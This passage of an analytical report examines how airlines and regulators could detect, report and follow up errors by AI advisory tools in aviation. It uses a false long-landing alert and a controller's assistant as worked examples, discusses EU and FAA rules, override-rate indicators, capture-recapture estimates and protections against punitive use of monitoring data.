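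| What did you expect? | No alert. We were on the correct path for the temporary threshold |
| What did you do? | Started to steepen the descent. The captain said "new threshold", I corrected, and we landed normally |
| Why did that make sense at the time? | The alert is usually right, and I could still see the old painted markings |
| What else was going on? | Low sun, a late change of speed from the controller, last flight of the day |
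| How could it have ended? | I might have descended towards the vehicles on the closed part |
| Have you seen or heard of this before? | Not myself. A colleague told me it "gets confused there" |
| Software version | 3.2, installed nine days earlier (entered automatically) |
| Technical log | Entry created with the same reference number (entered automatically) |

A defect entry would probably have read "spurious long landing alert". It would have left out the first officer's attempt to obey the alert, which is the dangerous part, and the colleague's remark, which suggests that other crews already know about the problem.

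The pilot doesn't have to decide whether the event belongs on a mandatory list. If the safety office thinks it does, the office can process the report as mandatory, provided the pilot sent it within the 72-hour legal limit.

### Connecting the technical log to the safety report

With an automatic link, the pilot writes one account, and the technical facts go into the maintenance log while the full account goes to the safety office. The link should also work in the other direction. When a pilot logs a defect in an advisory system, the software could prompt the pilot to say whether the defect affected what the crew did, and offer to start a safety report.

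The engineer in the example tests the camera and the computer, and both pass. The engineer can then release the aircraft, but the safety report stays open and includes the "no fault found" result. The next crew also learns from the log that the alert may be wrong on that runway.

Some evidence suggests that combining reporting channels adds information. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. It estimated that 91 per cent of these collisions reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the database and added details to another 7 per cent that someone else had already filed. A bird strike is much easier to recognise than a bad AI recommendation,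 so the 91 per cent figure is no guide to how many AI anomalies would be reported. The added details are more relevant because they show that two people can know different things about the same event.

The main difficulty is confidentiality. Maintenance staff, contractors and later crews can read a technical log, and the first officer won't admit there to following a false alert. Only the technical facts should be copied into the log. An airline would also have to connect software from different suppliers, which may cost more than any other change discussed here.

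EASA's *NPA 2025-102* (2025) proposes new guidance for organisations that design aircraft or manage their airworthiness, partly to align that guidance with the occurrence-reporting regulation. Clearer guidance would help, but an airline would still have to connect its own records.

### Reviewing the report together

A joint review brings together someone from operations, an engineer, a human-factors specialist and a data specialist. Ziakkas and colleagues want hazard identification to combine operational, human-factors and data-science expertise, and EASA suggests that aviation authorities set up similar groups that also include legal and cybersecurity experts. Neither offers evidence that such groups find more hazards than one good analyst who can phone other people. The argument for them is that an AI anomaly often has several partial explanations, and people from different fields are trained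 to see different ones.

In the example, the data specialist finds that aircraft with version 3.2 produced the alert on 11 of 14 landings on the shortened runway. Aircraft still using version 3.1 have landed there nine times without an alert. The camera works, but the updated model mistakes the old painted markings for the start of the runway, so it treats a correct approach as 600 metres too long.

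The human-factors specialist notices that the airline trains pilots to correct a long landing promptly, as the first officer began to do. The operations representative finds that the briefing for the airport covered the works but not the alert.

The group considers going back to version 3.1, but version 3.2 corrected a different error, and changing every aircraft would take two weeks. It chooses a temporary risk control instead. After the manufacturer confirms that switching off the long-landing alert is safe, crews do so before approaching any runway with a temporary threshold, and check their landing distance by the usual calculation. The briefing explains why. The drawback is that a crew that really is landing long will get no warning.

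The group then checks whether the control works. Over the next 30 landings on the runway, no crew steepens the approach in response to an alert, but four forget to switch it off. The airline adds the step to the approach checklist and checks again.

A meeting of four specialists takes too much time to hold for every odd output. The safety office could reserve it for reports in which someone nearly acted on bad advice, several people saw the same thing, or engineers found no fault. A small airline without a data specialist would have to borrow one from a partner or supplier. Someone must also have the authority to close the case. The Flight Safety Foundation advises deciding, before an AI tool enters service, who is responsible for its performance and data quality, for escalating problems, and for following through on corrective action. In EASA's fictional case, the concern faded because nobody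 had that responsibility.

### Replying when the fix takes months

The supplier in the example needs five months to collect images of shortened runways, retrain the model and get the new version approved. If the first officer hears nothing in that time, she may conclude that reporting was pointless, as many staff in Norman's study did.

But there is plenty to tell her before the software changes. On the first day, a named person can confirm that they have read her report. After the joint review, she can learn that the alert was wrong on 11 of 14 landings and that her report led to the new procedure. She can also hear when the supplier accepts the problem, when the fix is delayed and when the new version arrives. Each message takes a few minutes to write, and an update is worth sending even in a month with no progress.

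EASA points out that the full title of Regulation 376/2014 includes the "follow-up" of occurrences as well as their reporting, and that organisations far too often overlook the follow-up. Follow-up here means analysing a report and acting on it, but the reporter is the obvious person to tell about the result, and may also be able to say whether the proposed remedy would have helped.

If the supplier's fix takes longer than the three months of runway works, the alerts will stop before it arrives, and the airline may be tempted to close the case. The model would then make the same mistake at the next airport with a temporary threshold. The report should stay open until the new version has passed a test on such runways.

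### Telling the developer and other operators

Passing reports on to developers and other airlines helps to find errors that no single user or airline sees often enough to recognise. A developer may attribute one false alert to low sun, but can see a pattern if six airlines report false alerts on shortened runways. Sharing reports also warns crews who haven't met the problem yet.

Some channels already accept this kind of report. The *Occurrence Reporting* page of Patria, a Finnish aerospace company, invites people to report failures and defects to the holder of the design approval, and also anything they perceive as an actual or potential hazard. The false alert would qualify as a perceived hazard even though no part failed.

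Legal duties to report have more gaps. EASA explains that the reporting rules under its Basic Regulation apply alongside Regulation 376/2014 and, unlike that regulation, also cover organisations outside the EU that hold the relevant approvals. A software company that trains a model for an approval holder but has no approval itself may fall outside both. The airline or manufacturer then has to rely on its contract with that company. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends agreeing data rights, transparency and performance monitoring with suppliers in advance. A contract could also require the supplier to warn, within a fixed number of days, every customer that uses the affected version, and forbid the supplier from treating the customer's own safety reports as trade secrets.

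Sharing a report can reveal who was involved. If only one airline flies to the shortened runway, removing the first officer's name won't hide who she is. The supplier needs the camera images, the system version and the approach data, but not her word-for-word account of steepening the descent; "a pilot began to follow the alert" is enough. Other operators need even less, mainly the conditions in which the alert fails and what to do about it.

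More channels also create more places for a report to get stuck. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of staff, including pilots, dispatchers, controllers and technicians. Separate programmes can reach more people, but information then has to flow between them. Wei and Heim describe one option, a reporting standard shared by government, industry and non-profit organisations. A modest start for AI anomalies would be to use the same tags and version numbers in every programme.

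### Keeping reports apart from blame

The first officer's most useful answer could also get her into trouble. A written just culture policy would make that answer safer to give by committing managers not to judge decisions about AI advice by their outcome or use earlier reports against the people who filed them. It should also bar managers from disciplining individuals based on their override rates.

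Pilots and safety staff have both asked for limits of this kind. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association insists that the operational data pilots generate be protected from "punitive use". The Flight Safety Foundation advises against using safety AI outputs for inappropriate discipline.

Ziakkas and colleagues want organisations to emphasise "shared responsibility between humans and AI systems", while making clear that accountability rests with the organisation and its staff. A nervous pilot could take this wording to mean that she would share the credit with the AI but take the blame herself. It would be clearer to say which decisions belong to the pilot, which to the manager who introduced the tool and which to the supplier.

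No study seems to have tested whether such a policy makes reports about AI franker. Publishing the policy costs little, but negotiating it with unions and lawyers takes time, and one unfair disciplinary case could make it worthless. It also gives the employer fewer ways to deal with a pilot who dismisses alerts without reading them, unless this amounts to gross negligence.

An employer's policy can't control what happens in court, so one answer is to separate reporting from liability altogether. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and observed that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals need opposite designs. A regulator that receives voluntary reports directly won't learn much from them if the people responsible expect fines. Policymakers who want both learning and accountability may therefore need two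 systems.

Under EU Regulation 376/2014, the "sole objective" of occurrence reporting in aviation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to attribute blame or liability.

The argument also applies to companies, because a supplier that expects every report to be used in a damages claim has a reason to discourage its customers from writing them, or to dispute each one. Yet complete secrecy would let the supplier hide a model that keeps making the same error, and injured passengers need evidence. It is easier to encourage reporting and still provide that evidence if the protection covers people's accounts but not the facts. A court could still obtain the software records, test results and maintenance history through its own procedures, while the safety office kept the first officer's explanation of why she believed the alert. That wouldn't remove all fear, because the records might show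 what she did without showing why.

### What regulators require and propose

EASA's first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, are not yet binding. EASA published them on 10 November 2025, and its consultation list shows that comments closed on 10 March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to those comments. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

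EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators for their AI systems, detect deviations and keep traceable records to support investigations. Engineers could replay these records. But the requirements mostly cover what the organisation monitors, and a record of the false alert doesn't show that the first officer believed it.

In the same article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. If that is right, most anomalies in the next few years will involve advice that users can ignore, and finding them will depend on voluntary programmes.

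The FAA has guidance but no comparable proposal. AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, describes the FAA's 2024 roadmap as a 31-page document of guiding principles, developed through two years of meetings with industry. The roadmap can't oblige staff to report anything, so US reports about AI go through the existing voluntary and mandatory programmes. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA was in the group that helped EASA develop its proposal, alongside Boeing, Thales and Amazon. American and European rules may therefore still converge.

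The EU AI Act has its own duty to report serious incidents, in Article 73. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) lists "unexpected system behaviour", misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of incidents or malfunctions. However, the duty applies only if the malfunction caused, or probably caused, serious harm, and AI anomalies need a lower threshold than that.

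An AI system can cause harm indirectly. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, cites the draft's example of a system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to give harmful treatment. A controller who passes on an AI system's bad heading that seriously injures passengers would be in a similar position, but one who rejects the heading would not, because nobody is harmed.

Even the heading that injured passengers would not automatically fall under Article 73, the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, because the Act largely leaves aviation products to aviation law. Article 108 requires the Commission to take certain requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules. Those requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2, which EASA names as the reason for NPA 2025-07. That section does not include the duty to report incidents.

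The EU could have changed this in 2026, when it amended the AI Act and the aviation regulation. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the final law was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The law requires the Commission to carry the duty to report incidents over into the machinery industry's own rules, but it made only a technical correction for aviation.

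Aviation staff therefore still report AI problems under Regulation 376/2014. That is probably the better law for anomalies, because it covers events that could endanger someone if left uncorrected, whereas the AI Act requires reports only after serious harm. An airline can already ask staff to report false alerts and strange headings through its existing voluntary reporting system.

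## Can recorded data reveal what people do not report?

If a controller rejects an AI assistant's suggested heading towards a thunderstorm and doesn't report it, recorded data may still reveal the event. The assistant's log may contain the suggestion, and the radio and radar recordings contain the heading he gave instead and the aircraft's path. An analyst could find the event by comparing these records, but she wouldn't learn that he had nearly read out the assistant's heading.

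### What each record can show

Airlines already search recordings for events that nobody reported. In flight data monitoring, which several large European airlines began in the 1970s, software scans data from routine flights for signs of trouble, such as a long landing. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum's *Breaking the Silos* (2024), a guide to good practice, explains that flight data alone can show at best what happened, not why, and after a near collision may not show even that. The Forum therefore recommends combining flight data with other information, including weather, traffic, crew duty hours, maintenance history and safety reports. An airline could also include logs from its AI systems.

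Some programmes also send trained observers to watch ordinary work. In a line operations safety audit, an observer sits in the cockpit on a normal flight and notes the problems the crew meet and how they deal with them. Observers can spot workarounds that the crew no longer think worth mentioning. But they see only a small share of flights, and crews may be more careful when watched.

Suppose the assistant recommends the thunderstorm heading to a busy controller, who reads it to the pilot, and the pilot refuses it. Each source could provide different information about what happened.

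| Source | What it could show | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI system log | The advice, the time, the software version and any confidence level on display | Whether the controller looked at the weather |
| Flight data | That the aircraft stayed on its old heading | That anyone had suggested another one |
| Radio recording | The controller's instruction and the pilot's refusal | Doubts that nobody said aloud |
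| Observer | The controller's workload, and where he was looking | The same problem on every other shift |
| The controller's report | What he expected, understood and doubted | Anything he didn't notice or preferred to leave out |

The Flight Safety Foundation expects AI analysis of radio communications to help find events that go unreported. A search for pilots who refused a heading because of weather might find this event, even if nobody involved linked the refusal to the assistant.

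Recordings matter most when people report nothing because they noticed nothing. Vink (2023), in *The future of Just Culture with AI Investigation Tools*, says that in up to 80 per cent of occurrences, people didn't know they had made an error. Vink leads human performance work at Austro Control, the Austrian air traffic service, but the presentation gives no source for the figure. It also describes how frequent roster changes lead to overtime and ad hoc duties, so the right staff aren't available, supervisors split busy sectors too late, and controllers become overloaded. No single controller could easily report this problem, because a controller would notice the overload but might not connect it with the roster.

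Only the controller can explain why he read out the heading, because the recordings would look much the same whether he trusted the assistant or never checked the weather.

### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Ziakkas and colleagues propose three indicators that might warn of trouble before anyone is harmed: trends in how often people override the AI, how often human and AI decisions conflict, and anomalies in how the AI signals its confidence. They don't suggest thresholds or test the indicators on data.

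A controller who catches an AI's bad advice has prevented a problem and usually has no reason to report it, so counting overrides is an attractive way to find these cases. In the third report of their series on emerging hazards, the National Academies argue that operational data can make this human contribution to safety easier to see and measure. But the number of overrides depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how carefully people check it.

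The figures below are invented. They assume that an assistant gives 10,000 recommendations in each period and that controllers never reject good advice.

| | First six months | Next six months |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that controllers overrode | 150 | 40 |
| Share of wrong recommendations that they overrode | 75% | 40% |
| Wrong recommendations that they followed | 50 | 60 |
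| Overrides as a share of all recommendations | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The assistant made half as many errors as before, but the controllers' checking became so much worse that they followed more bad advice. A manager who saw only the last row might conclude that the assistant had improved without noticing that the checking had worsened. If the controllers had still caught 75 per cent of the errors, they would have followed only 25 wrong recommendations, and the override rate would also have fallen, to 0.75 per cent.

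A rising override rate is just as hard to interpret. The AI may have become worse, or people may be checking it more carefully or rejecting more good advice. If the controllers had also rejected 300 good recommendations in the first period, the override rate would have been 4.5 per cent, and two thirds of the overrides would have been mistakes.

To separate these explanations, reviewers have to judge which recommendations were wrong. They could examine a random sample without being told what the controller did, since knowing might influence their judgment. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. In the second period, a sample of 500 accepted recommendations would contain only about three wrong ones. Reviewers would find more by concentrating on difficult conditions, such as storms that are breaking up, where later weather recordings show whether the heading was safe. Simulator sessions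 with planted errors can directly measure whether controllers check recommendations, although controllers may be more alert there than during a quiet shift.

Even recording an override can be difficult. A controller can reject a Level 1 assistant's advice by doing something else, so software has to compare the advice with the instruction the controller gave. If the assistant recommends a heading of 240 degrees and the controller gives 245, that probably isn't an override. If the controller gives 240 two minutes later, they may have followed the advice or reached the same conclusion themselves.

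### Conflicting decisions and confidence signals

The rate of conflicting decisions has a similar weakness. Once a controller has seen the assistant's advice, her decision is no longer independent of it, so her agreement may mean only that she went along with it.

An organisation can get a fairer comparison before it introduces the tool. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends first running AI alongside existing processes and comparing the results. Its advice concerns AI tools for safety analysis, but the same approach would work for an assistant in a control room. During the trial, the assistant would record its recommendations without showing them to the controllers. If the controllers' decisions differ from the assistant's recommendations in 8 per cent of cases at first, and in only 2 per cent after they begin to see them, the recommendations have apparently changed a substantial number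 of decisions, for better or worse.

Reviewers could then look for situations in which controllers stopped disagreeing with the assistant. If controllers used to reject most of its headings near storms that were breaking up, and now accept them although neither the model nor the weather has changed, they may have stopped relying on their own judgement. Reviewers can see this change without deciding whether each recommendation was right.

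The basic test of a confidence signal is whether the stated confidence matches the results. If the assistant marks 200 recommendations as 90 per cent certain, about 180 should be right. If only 140 are, the inflated ratings encourage users to trust it too much. Some anomalies can be detected without knowing the right answer, such as confidence that jumps between nearly identical situations or stays high in weather unlike anything in the training data.

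The Flight Safety Foundation wants AI tools to display a message such as "I don't know" when confidence is too low, and to refer those cases to a person. Logs could show whether users respond to such messages. If controllers accept low-confidence advice as often and as quickly as high-confidence advice, they may not be reading the confidence level, or they may have learned that it means little. The organisation would have to ask the controllers to find out which explanation is right.

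### Estimating what both sources missed

Logs and reports both miss events, but together they can give a rough idea of how many. Suppose that in one year the logs flag 120 events in which an assistant gave bad advice, staff report 30, and 20 appear in both. These figures are invented too.

The logs contain 20 of the 30 reported events, or two thirds. If they also contain two thirds of all the events, the total is 180:

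120 × 30 / 20 = 180

The two sources together contain 130 different events, so about 50 are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Both sources cover the same assistant, workplace and period.
- Every event in either source really happened, and analysts match each report to the right log entry. If they failed to recognise three of the 20 matches, the estimate would rise from 180 to about 212.
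- An event's presence in the logs doesn't make anyone more or less likely to report it.
- Every event has the same chance of appearing in the logs, and the same chance of appearing in the reports.

The last assumption is the least realistic. Software can easily flag a heading straight into a large storm, and a controller would find it hard to ignore, but both may miss a slightly late turn. In the next example, the logs and reports have the same totals as before, but 320 events actually occurred.

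| | Obvious events | Subtle events | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 100 | 220 | 320 |
| In the logs | 76 | 44 | 120 |
| In the reports | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| In both | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Estimate from the formula | 100 | 220 | 180 |

The estimate for all events is much too low because obvious events make up most of the overlap between the logs and the reports, which makes the logs look more complete than they are. The logs contain two thirds of the reported events, but only 37.5 per cent of the events that happened.

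Separate estimates for obvious and subtle events solve the problem in this example, but they would be unreliable in practice. The estimate of 220 subtle events depends on a single match, and a second match would halve it. Even if every assumption held, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 140 to 215 around the original estimate of 180.

The result can also be too high. If the logs mostly flag advice that people rejected, and staff mostly report advice they wrongly followed, few events will appear in both sources and the formula will give a large total. The method also can't count events that neither source could contain, such as bad advice that looks reasonable to both the software and the user.

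A reporting tool could break the third assumption by accident. If a controller presses a button that both marks the event in the log and starts a report, one decision creates both records. Analysts should count such an event in the logs only if the software would have flagged it without the button press.

Despite these problems, the estimate is more useful than a count of reports. If the flagged entries are genuine, a safety manager with 30 reports would learn that there were at least 130 events, and probably many more.

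### Sorting more reports with the same staff

Finding more events creates more work for people who are already busy. In *AI and Data 4 Safety*, Rowan Powel, who heads safety data management at EASA, says that reports in its member states doubled in eight years, but staffing levels "didn't, and they won't". EASA itself received 18,000 reports in 2024, including follow-ups to earlier ones.

In 2025 EASA was developing AI tools to summarise reports, suggest codes, highlight changes in updated reports and propose a risk classification. Staff would still review the results. The FAA's *Leveraging Generative Pre-Trained Large Language Models to Support Data-Informed Safety Decision Making* describes research prototypes that extract safety events from written reports so that analysts don't have to do it by hand.

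In its safety magazine, EASA adds that organisations already use AI to group similar reports and decide which ones to read first. This could help find AI anomalies that reporters describe without mentioning AI. For example, a language model could group three differently worded accounts of bad headings near breaking storms, and an analyst could then check whether they involved the same AI assistant.

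Published tests give mixed results. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, asked language models to assign human-factors codes to accounts of about 100 accidents in general aviation, which mostly means private flying. Each accident could have several of the ten codes, such as poor judgement or inadequate training.

| Model | All codes exactly right | At least one code right |
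|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the task | 18% | 88% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 12% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7% | 88% |

The trained model found about 69 per cent of the correct codes, and about half of the codes it assigned were wrong. This accuracy may be good enough to suggest which reports an analyst should read, but not to count causes without checking the codes.

*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a harder task, extracting hazards, human actions and other facts from US accident narratives and identifying which ones led to which. The researchers scored the models with F1, which penalises both missed and false items. On 300 narratives, a very small model scored at best 32 per cent for the facts and 7 per cent for the links between them. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, reached 51 and 35 per cent, but on only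 35 narratives. The links matter for AI anomalies because an analyst needs to know whether the AI's advice led to a pilot's turn or came after it.

Other results look much better partly because researchers measured something different. Nanyonga and colleagues cite a study in which about 95 per cent of the causes that models extracted were correct when checked against the original reports. That figure doesn't count the causes the models missed. By the same measure, a search tool that found only five of 20 reports about AI, with no false matches, would score 100 per cent.

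These tests used small or outdated models, so the best current models would probably do better. None of them measured how well a model finds reports about AI anomalies. An organisation could test this by having two analysts label a few hundred reports and comparing the model's results with theirs.

The model's training target also matters. Verhagen, Kekoc and colleagues (2025), in *Automated aircraft defect risk analysis utilising maintenance and pilot reports*, trained language models on tens of thousands of defect reports to predict which defects would lead to a delayed or cancelled flight. That target makes sense for planning maintenance, but a false long-landing alert that didn't delay the next departure would rank low, even if a pilot had nearly obeyed it.

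Powel worries that AI tools may "smooth the data" until important details disappear. Those details matter because serious accidents come from unusual events or from ordinary ones that combine in unusual ways. A report may also pass through one AI tool at the airline and another at the authority, each of which changes the account slightly.

Past data can also make a new hazard look implausible. Mascia and colleagues generate hazard scenarios from old reports, and one version of their method scores each combination of causes by how much of it has a precedent. If storms had led to a certain outcome before but bad AI advice never had, alone or with a storm, the combination would score 0.5 out of 2. The researchers intend the score to help experts explore scenarios and don't treat it as a probability. Still, an analyst who read only the high-scoring scenarios would tend to miss hazards that nobody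 had reported.

A safety office can check for this by reading some of the reports its software ranks as unimportant. Suppose the software gives 2,000 reports a low rank each month, and an analyst reads 100 of them at random. If three are important, there are probably about 60 in the whole group. The estimate is rough, but the office could use it to decide whether to trust the ranking.

### When monitoring becomes policing

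Managers can use an override log to find a controller's mistakes as easily as the assistant's. They could also rank controllers by how often each one rejects advice, and question those with the highest and lowest rates. Controllers might then override harmless recommendations to look alert, or accept doubtful ones to look cooperative, and the override rate would no longer measure how well they check the assistant's advice.

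Voluntary reporting could suffer too. A controller who believes his employer is looking for mistakes in the log has less reason to add a frank account of what he was thinking. The Flight Safety Foundation lists loss of employee trust as a risk if staff see safety data as surveillance. Vink likewise describes suspicion and hostility when a tool reveals people's honest mistakes. Kirwan, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, cites research on monitoring workers' behaviour and emotions, which can make them feel that their organisation doesn't trust them. These concerns are reasonable, but nobody seems to have compared the number of voluntary reports before and after an employer began monitoring how staff use AI.

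Flight data monitoring raised the same problem long before AI, and regulators and airlines have developed protections. The UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring-aeroplanes* requires a monitoring programme for aeroplanes over 27,000 kilograms. The programme must be non-punitive and protect the people the data comes from. Under the accompanying guidance, *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, only authorised people may see the data, and airline management and crew representatives sign a written procedure for keeping crew identities confidential.

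In the United States, the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from approved programmes in enforcement action against an operator or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) keeps such data from the public when the agency receives it. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* limits disclosure of flight data, voluntary reports, line observation audits and information collected for a safety management system.

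The enforcement rule restricts the FAA but not employers, so staff also need an agreement with their employer. Uganda's civil aviation authority, the UCAA, describes one arrangement in which a crew representative, or another person both sides trust, can identify the crew member and follow up confidentially. If someone poses a continuing unacceptable risk, the airline can take further action under a procedure both sides agreed to before the event.

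This arrangement would suit AI logs well. The trusted person could call the controller and say, "At 16:40 the assistant gave you a heading towards a storm, and you chose another. What did you see?" The controller could explain that he had nearly read out the assistant's heading, and the safety office would receive his account without his name. The same person could match reports to log entries for the estimate of missed events, since whoever does the matching has to see who filed each report.

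Kirwan wants middle managers to make sure that AI assistants don't police staff or act as "snitches" on them. He would still let an assistant compare what people do with what the procedures require, because the procedures are often what needs to change. If the logs showed that most controllers skip a mandatory weather check when busy, a manager could, under Kirwan's condition, use this to change the rule but not to discipline the controllers.

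A complete ban on identifying individuals would go too far, because a pilot who dismisses every alert unread could endanger passengers. The Ugandan procedure deals with that case without giving managers general access to the data. Vink adds that just culture policies must apply to everyone, not only to front-line staff.

These agreements take time to negotiate. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) updates its guidance on flight data monitoring but delays the changes until January 2028, partly because airlines may need to revise their agreements with crew representatives. An airline that buys an AI tool may have much less time, since the tool could start recording users' responses on its first day. The supplier may also keep its own copy of these records, which the airline's existing flight data agreement may not cover. Before the tool enters service, staff representatives should ask what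 it records, who can see the records and how long each company will keep them.
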